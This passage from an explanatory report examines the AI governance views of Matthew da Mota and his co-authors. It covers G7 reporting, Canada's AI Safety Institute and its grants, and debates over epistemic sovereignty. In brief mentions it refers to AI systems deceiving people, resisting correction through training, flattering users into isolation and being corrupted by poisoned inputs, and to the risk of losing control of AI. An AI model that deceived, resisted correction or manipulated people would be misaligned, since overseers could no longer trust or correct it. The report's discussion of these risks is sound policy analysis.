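The European Union is a test of the other option, a separate mandatory system alongside the G7's. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* examines where version 2.0 and the EU's rules overlap and differ. The OECD warns that taking part in the G7 system does not count as compliance with other frameworks, so a company cannot assume that one report will satisfy both.

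G7 digital ministers returned to the security of frontier AI at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. Their chair's statement left open the option of a high-level expert group, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). If ministers create it, the group might eventually do some of the work da Mota and his co-authors had in mind.

### His comments on the AI summits

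Da Mota has written little about the AI summit series, the intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. His clearest remark is in the G7 article, where he, Hall and Osborne observed that after the Paris summit of February 2025, and amid trade wars and a US-China AI race, governments were putting rapid adoption ahead of safety and regulation. They did not attribute the shift to the summit alone.

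*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, is much harsher. It accuses the summit of turning to boosterism instead of facing the risks of AGI. That judgment should not be attributed to da Mota.

On 11 February 2025, he took part in an official side event in Paris, a discussion of trust in AI hosted by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. ENS-PSL's *Building Trust in AI*, the French programme page, gives the date as 11/02/2025. The English speaker page puts the month first, so its date can be misread as November. KMDI's *Building Trust in AI*, a University of Toronto account of the session, confirms that it took place in February.

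At that session da Mota distinguished between a machine's trustworthiness and the trust between people and the institutions that use it. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system might be very accurate, but patients could still reasonably distrust the hospital if it hid mistakes or gave them no way to appeal. Da Mota also co-wrote a forthcoming paper on the subject, led by Beth Coleman. It was Cass-Beggs, another panelist, who spoke about international governance.

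Neither the G7 article nor the scenarios report assesses the 2024 Seoul summit or the February 2026 New Delhi summit, so da Mota's views on them remain unclear. The treaty paper by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which da Mota did not write, notes that countries promised at Seoul to work on common thresholds for severe risks. The New Delhi summit took place eight months after the G7 article came out, and its programme included a session on the Reporting Framework on 17 February, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

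### Can small steps lead to a global agreement?

A better questionnaire falls far short of a worldwide power to stop ASI. It would not prevent a company from building anything, and China is not in the G7. Da Mota and his co-authors called their plan "a piecemeal approach in a geopolitical environment that demands no more", but added that the threat required at least that much.

There is a good case for starting this way, because the Reporting Framework already has American support, which a treaty restricting AI development would struggle to win. Regular reports could also give governments common terms for risks and incidents, and officials who know how to assess them, both of which a licensing agency would need. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that only a network of separate efforts can keep up with AI. But they see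 the network as an alternative to centralized governance, whereas Cass-Beggs and da Mota want to lay the foundations for a stronger agreement.

The main problem is time. The G7 process took about three years to produce a second version of a voluntary questionnaire, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AGI could be only one or two years away. Treaties can be slow too. Countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions, did not take effect until 2005.

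The ozone treaties are a more hopeful example. Countries agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and, only two years later, on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available. Frontier AI also has few developers, but a government that believes ASI would bring military dominance has no obvious substitute for it. Small steps are therefore unlikely to produce a binding agreement by themselves. They are more useful as preparation for when the leading powers decide they need one.

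Contacts between the United States and China in autumn 2026 suggest that such a moment is possible, though it has not arrived. After a September summit, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

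US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's list includes a similar measure. But Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Without a text, neither side can easily show that the other has broken the agreement, and nothing made public so far provides for inspections or limits on developing ASI.

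The talks make arms control look more feasible than it did when da Mota and his co-authors wrote their G7 article. They also show that the two leading powers can begin without waiting for other countries to do the preparatory work. Other countries could still help with details, such as what counts as an incident and what each side must report. An incident channel works better if both sides settle those questions in advance, and the G7 has been asking companies similar ones since 2025.

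## What does he think Canada should do about AI?

Da Mota has given Canada two main pieces of advice. In 2024, he and Cass-Beggs urged the country to specialize in AI safety and concentrate on the worst global risks. Writing alone, he has argued that Canada should govern how AI enters the libraries, laboratories and public bodies that hold its knowledge.

### A safety institute for a country without a leading developer

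The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 to fund and carry out AI safety research. Its initial budget was $50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The institute has two research streams. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, funds projects that independent researchers propose, while the National Research Council runs projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs expected the council's stream to include classified work.

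A month after CAISI's launch, they welcomed it but doubted that it would put global catastrophic risks first. They also wanted it to spend some of its research money on governance, because better engineering can't settle who should decide when a company may build a system with dangerous abilities, how much public danger is acceptable in return for the benefits, or how governments should respond together to an emergency. They thought Canada's legal scholars, social scientists and humanities researchers could help answer these questions.

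They argue for specializing in safety partly because the next general-purpose models may cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, which makes Canada unlikely to produce the next OpenAI or Anthropic. It is also unclear whether anyone can make such systems reliable enough for wide use without severe risks. Canada might therefore gain more from smaller systems designed to be safe from the start, and from expertise in testing, verification and diplomacy.

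This is a strong argument for research, since a good testing method costs far less than a frontier model and other countries can use it too. It is less certain as a business plan, because customers may prefer a more capable system to a more reliable one. A safe Canadian model would also do little to protect Canadians from a dangerous foreign one. Foreign developers would have to adopt Canadian methods, either by choice or because their governments required it.

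Cass-Beggs gave much of this advice before da Mota did. In his April 2024 article, *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, he called for governance research and new approaches to reliably safe AI. He also wanted a central body in government to turn CAISI's findings into policy, an idea missing from the joint article. The joint article added the argument that Canada should specialize because it probably won't host a leading developer.

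### What CAISI has done since

CAISI's public research programme began with different priorities. Lowey's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025) reports that in February 2025 its co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, planned to start with current and emerging risks such as deepfakes, misinformation and bias, rather than the possible long-term threat to human survival. CAISI can advise the government about a dangerous system, but it has no regulatory power to stop a company from releasing one.

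The first grants largely reflected that plan. CIFAR gave ten projects $100,000 each, Brooks reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (2025). One of them, led by AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). That work could help researchers detect deception by a more dangerous system.

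Two larger projects, one on AI's bias against certain dialects and the other on fake AI-generated content in court, received $700,000 each, according to Academica Group's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026) puts CIFAR's 2025 awards at $2.4 million, so these two projects account for about 58 percent of the total. Both problems matter, but neither is the kind of global catastrophe that da Mota and Cass-Beggs wanted CAISI to put first.

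The programme moved closer to their advice in February 2026, when CIFAR funded four alignment projects through an international coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Each project received $165,000 for a year, according to Brooks's *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (2026). One team is looking for mathematical guarantees about groups of AI agents. Another is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists it.

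A third team wants to estimate the chance of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model did something dangerous once in every million uses, a company that tested it 10,000 times would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. But a service with ten million uses a day would produce about ten such failures each day.

CIFAR has also funded research beyond computer science, though not quite the kind da Mota and Cass-Beggs described. In March 2026 it announced eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, worth over $1 million in total, according to Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026). Their topics include Indigenous governance of AI, the certification of AI for professional work, and defences against AI persuasion in public consultations. None of the eight focuses on who should authorize the most dangerous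 systems or how countries should handle an AI emergency together.

The government has since given CAISI a larger role. In June 2026 it promised another $50 million for tracking emerging risks, technical research and open evaluations of AI models. Britain launched its own institute with £100 million (about $170 million Canadian), according to the Public Policy Forum's *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*.

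In September, Prime Minister Carney signed an international Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. A day later, AI minister Evan Solomon said he had talked with his G7 counterparts about creating an international AI safety organization, as Karadeglija reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In October, Canada and Britain agreed to share more information about frontier AI, including through intelligence channels, and to explore joint evaluations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that houses CAISI, announced the agreement in *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

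By late 2026, Canada was doing much more of what da Mota and Cass-Beggs had recommended, but there is no evidence that their article caused the change. CIFAR's grants are only the public side of CAISI, and if the National Research Council does classified work, that work could have quite different priorities.

### Libraries, research and the firms that supply them

In his essay on libraries and research institutions, da Mota accepts that AI can help with cataloguing, digitizing documents and finding links between fields. But he worries that institutions are adopting it before they understand its effects. Students may hand over to AI the tasks that used to teach them critical thinking. Invented facts may weaken trust in information, and biased data may narrow the range of ideas. He also lists more concrete dangers, such as lost or corrupted data, attacks that feed malicious material to AI tools,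 and contracts that give suppliers an institution's data without fair payment. He finds it deeply worrying that some administrators will see fewer library jobs as a saving.

Da Mota warns most strongly against a few firms owning both academic material and the means of searching it, which he thinks would be "a disaster for academic freedom and diversity of thought." The few companies that make AI tools for libraries, including Elsevier and Clarivate, are large firms that also own most copyrighted academic material.

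Suppose a university rents its journals and its AI research assistant from the same company. The assistant could favour the company's own journals, and a student who read only the assistant's summary would not know what was missing. The university could switch to another assistant, but the new one would need the first company's permission to read those journals. Da Mota is concerned that companies would have this power, but he gives no case of one abusing it.

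He wants researchers, librarians and archivists to agree on what research is for before they choose tools. Their rules should keep material intact and in context, make the use of AI visible, and respect Indigenous communities' right to limit access to their data. Contracts should also take into account that a supplier that trains a model on personal data could keep using that data indefinitely.

At the time, da Mota saw no sign that the government considered this a priority, and research institutions were too scattered to write one policy for the whole sector. He therefore supported a national standard, CAN/DGSI 128, whose drafting team he chaired, and hoped it might lead to an international one. A shared standard could help a small library bargain with a large supplier. But standards are usually voluntary unless a law, funder or contract requires them.

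He has since sounded more sceptical about the organizations that write standards. At a conference at Ivey Business School in May 2026, he warned that large technology companies had heavily captured these organizations, according to Sahar's *AI Governance* (2026), a conference summary drafted partly with AI tools. The essay had mentioned the criticism that industry dominates standards, but argued that broad participation could make them democratic. If he is right about capture, that participation will be hard to achieve, and the companies he wants to restrain could help write the standards that apply to them.

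*Move Deliberately and Build Things*, which da Mota wrote with Shirley Anne Scharf, focuses on government. Queen's University describes its subject as a framework for trustworthy adoption of AI. The title reverses the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things".

### Owning computers and controlling knowledge

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Government of Canada published in June 2026, aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 and to make Canada less dependent on foreign technology. The government plans to build a public supercomputer and to spend another $700 million, 14 times the new money for CAISI, on affordable Canadian computing power for small and medium-sized businesses. It is also finalizing partnerships for large data centres, with a proposed capacity of 850 megawatts by 2030.

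The Canadian SHIELD Institute, where da Mota now works, scored the strategy poorly on sovereignty, and The Wire Report interviewed him about the rating. In August, he made his own criticism in a forum on AI and national security published by the Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research network. He argued that the government treats sovereignty as an industrial matter of chips, models and data centres, and so mistakes ownership for control.

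For example, moving a federal department's AI assistant from an American company's data centre to a Canadian one would make it harder for a foreign government to seize the data or shut down the service. But if the department kept the same foreign model, a foreign company would still have decided what the model learned and how it tended to answer. If officials had also stopped checking those answers, the department would depend on someone else's judgment even though it owned its computers.

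Da Mota wrote that the sovereignty that matters "is epistemic", meaning it concerns knowledge. In his view, a country has this sovereignty if it can set the terms on which AI enters the institutions that hold its knowledge, and can preserve the human judgment needed to check that knowledge. He considers this a security matter because an enemy wouldn't have to defeat Canada in battle if it could make Canadians distrust what they know. Deepfakes are cheap to make, chatbots can flatter people into isolation, and a few malicious inputs can corrupt a widely used model.

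He sees a similar danger in the armed forces. AI that helps officers make decisions may introduce bias, weaken their skills and make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. But he thinks Canada would fall behind if it adopted too little AI. He also thinks nobody understands AI's effect on warfare well enough to know how much to rely on it.

His practical proposals are public research archives that can prove where their records came from and whether anyone has altered them, and rules for how public institutions buy and admit AI. He wants both in place before institutions add AI.

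His criticism is partly unfair, because the strategy does address control and judgment. The government insists that Canadian law should govern essential infrastructure, and it promises human oversight of meaningful decisions, free AI training and a certification scheme for trustworthy products. But its two largest named investments in data, worth $200 million together, are both in health, and it announced nothing comparable for research archives. Human oversight also works only if the person in charge still knows how to do the job without AI. Eom (2026), in *AI for All, Security for Whom?*, likewise found a strategy that uses the language of security but is built mainly around industry.

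Epistemic sovereignty carries its own risk because a government with power over what da Mota calls the "knowledge pipeline" might use that power to favour convenient facts. Records of origin are fairly safe because they show who produced a document and whether it has changed, without requiring officials to rule on whether it is true. Rules about which AI systems may enter a university or archive would give officials more influence. Da Mota stresses independent judgment and open science, but he doesn't explain who would make those rules or how researchers could challenge them.

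At the Ivey conference, he defined sovereignty more broadly, as a country's ability to exert governance and law over its markets, systems and digital infrastructure. He argued that Canada has no meaningful sovereignty of this kind over AI. It has laws, but little ability to enforce them on the systems people use every day. This definition fits his August argument, because rules about how AI enters an archive have little effect if Canada can't enforce them on the supplier. It also gives infrastructure more importance than the August article does.

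### Other answers at the August forum

Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security also thought the strategy was too narrow, but for a different reason. He wanted Canada to treat four dangers as national security concerns: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, war between great powers, and catastrophic misuse. He argued that Canada should prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI, and cited as support the scenario exercise that CIGI ran with the Privy Council Office, which da Mota had helped to report.

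Devlen argued that all of these dangers except loss of control could arrive before AI surpasses human intelligence. He answered the objection that Canada won't build AGI by saying that this gives the country more reason to shape the rules while it can. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs had started from nearly the same premise in 2024 and used it to argue that Canada should specialize in safety. Devlen wanted a government mandate and a budget to address the four dangers.

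He exaggerated when he wrote that the strategy's idea of protection covers only privacy and online harms. The government also promises to work with frontier AI companies and allies against cyber and national security threats from advanced systems. But it doesn't name loss of control or great power war as dangers to prepare for, so his main criticism holds.

Jennifer Irish and Dave McMahon viewed the strategy more favourably, calling it a good foundation. Irish is a former Canadian diplomat, and McMahon has held leadership posts in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Their first priority was trusted Canadian data, computing power and digital infrastructure, and Canada's own means of collecting intelligence. They argued this would reduce reliance on foreign technology for critical security work. In their view, partners such as European countries could add to Canadian capacity but should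 not replace it. They also shared da Mota's concern about disinformation and wanted to use AI to detect it.

The clearest conflict is over computing power. Da Mota wrote that more of it would not change Canada's dependence on models owned by a few foreign firms, while Irish and McMahon expected it to reduce dependence. Both views are partly right. New data centres don't give Canada control over a model that a foreign company keeps on its own servers, but they do let Canada run models from Canadian companies, or open ones that anyone can download, under its own law. Da Mota's secure archives would also need trustworthy computers, so he has good reason to want some of the same infrastructure.

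Devlen and da Mota disagree about which AI risks should come first. Da Mota called the transformation of the knowledge environment the greatest security risk from AI, and his forum article doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of control. Devlen gave priority to dangers that might prove irreversible for the whole world. Da Mota also described the change he fears as potentially irreversible, but the two dangers need separate measures. A treaty on superintelligence would not stop Canadian officials from trusting a faulty chatbot, and a foreign laboratory could still lose control of its AI however good the archives were.

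The three proposals can work together because they protect against different failures. If a foreign supplier cut off a hospital's AI system, Canadian computing power could keep a replacement running. If the system gave corrupted advice, doctors would need reliable records and enough skill to notice. Against an uncontrolled AI abroad, Canada would depend mostly on the international cooperation Devlen wants. The difficulty is dividing limited money and attention among the proposals, and none of the forum's authors estimated what theirs would cost.

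### Did his emphasis change?

Da Mota had both concerns from early on, but knowledge and sovereignty have been more prominent in his work since spring 2026. He wrote the libraries essay and the December 2024 article on CAISI while managing the Global AI Risks Initiative. In spring 2025 he was working on the Ottawa scenarios and the research standard at the same time.

The sequence in 2026 looks more like a shift, with the scenarios report in February, the public services paper in April, the Ivey conference in May and the forum article in August. But the scenarios report grew out of the March 2025 workshop, so his work on superintelligence may be older than the publication date suggests. The August article was also a short answer to a question about Canada's strategy, so the absence of global catastrophe from it does not mean that he had stopped worrying about it.

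Who da Mota wrote with explains the pattern at least as well as when he wrote. Cass-Beggs co-wrote all his main writings on superintelligence and loss of control. The pieces on AI that he wrote alone, the libraries essay and the forum article, concentrate on knowledge and the institutions that keep it.

In his August article, da Mota raises fears much like those of the Ottawa participants about lost skills and reliance on AI for information, but he presents them as threats to Canada's own judgment, without the wider story about superintelligence.
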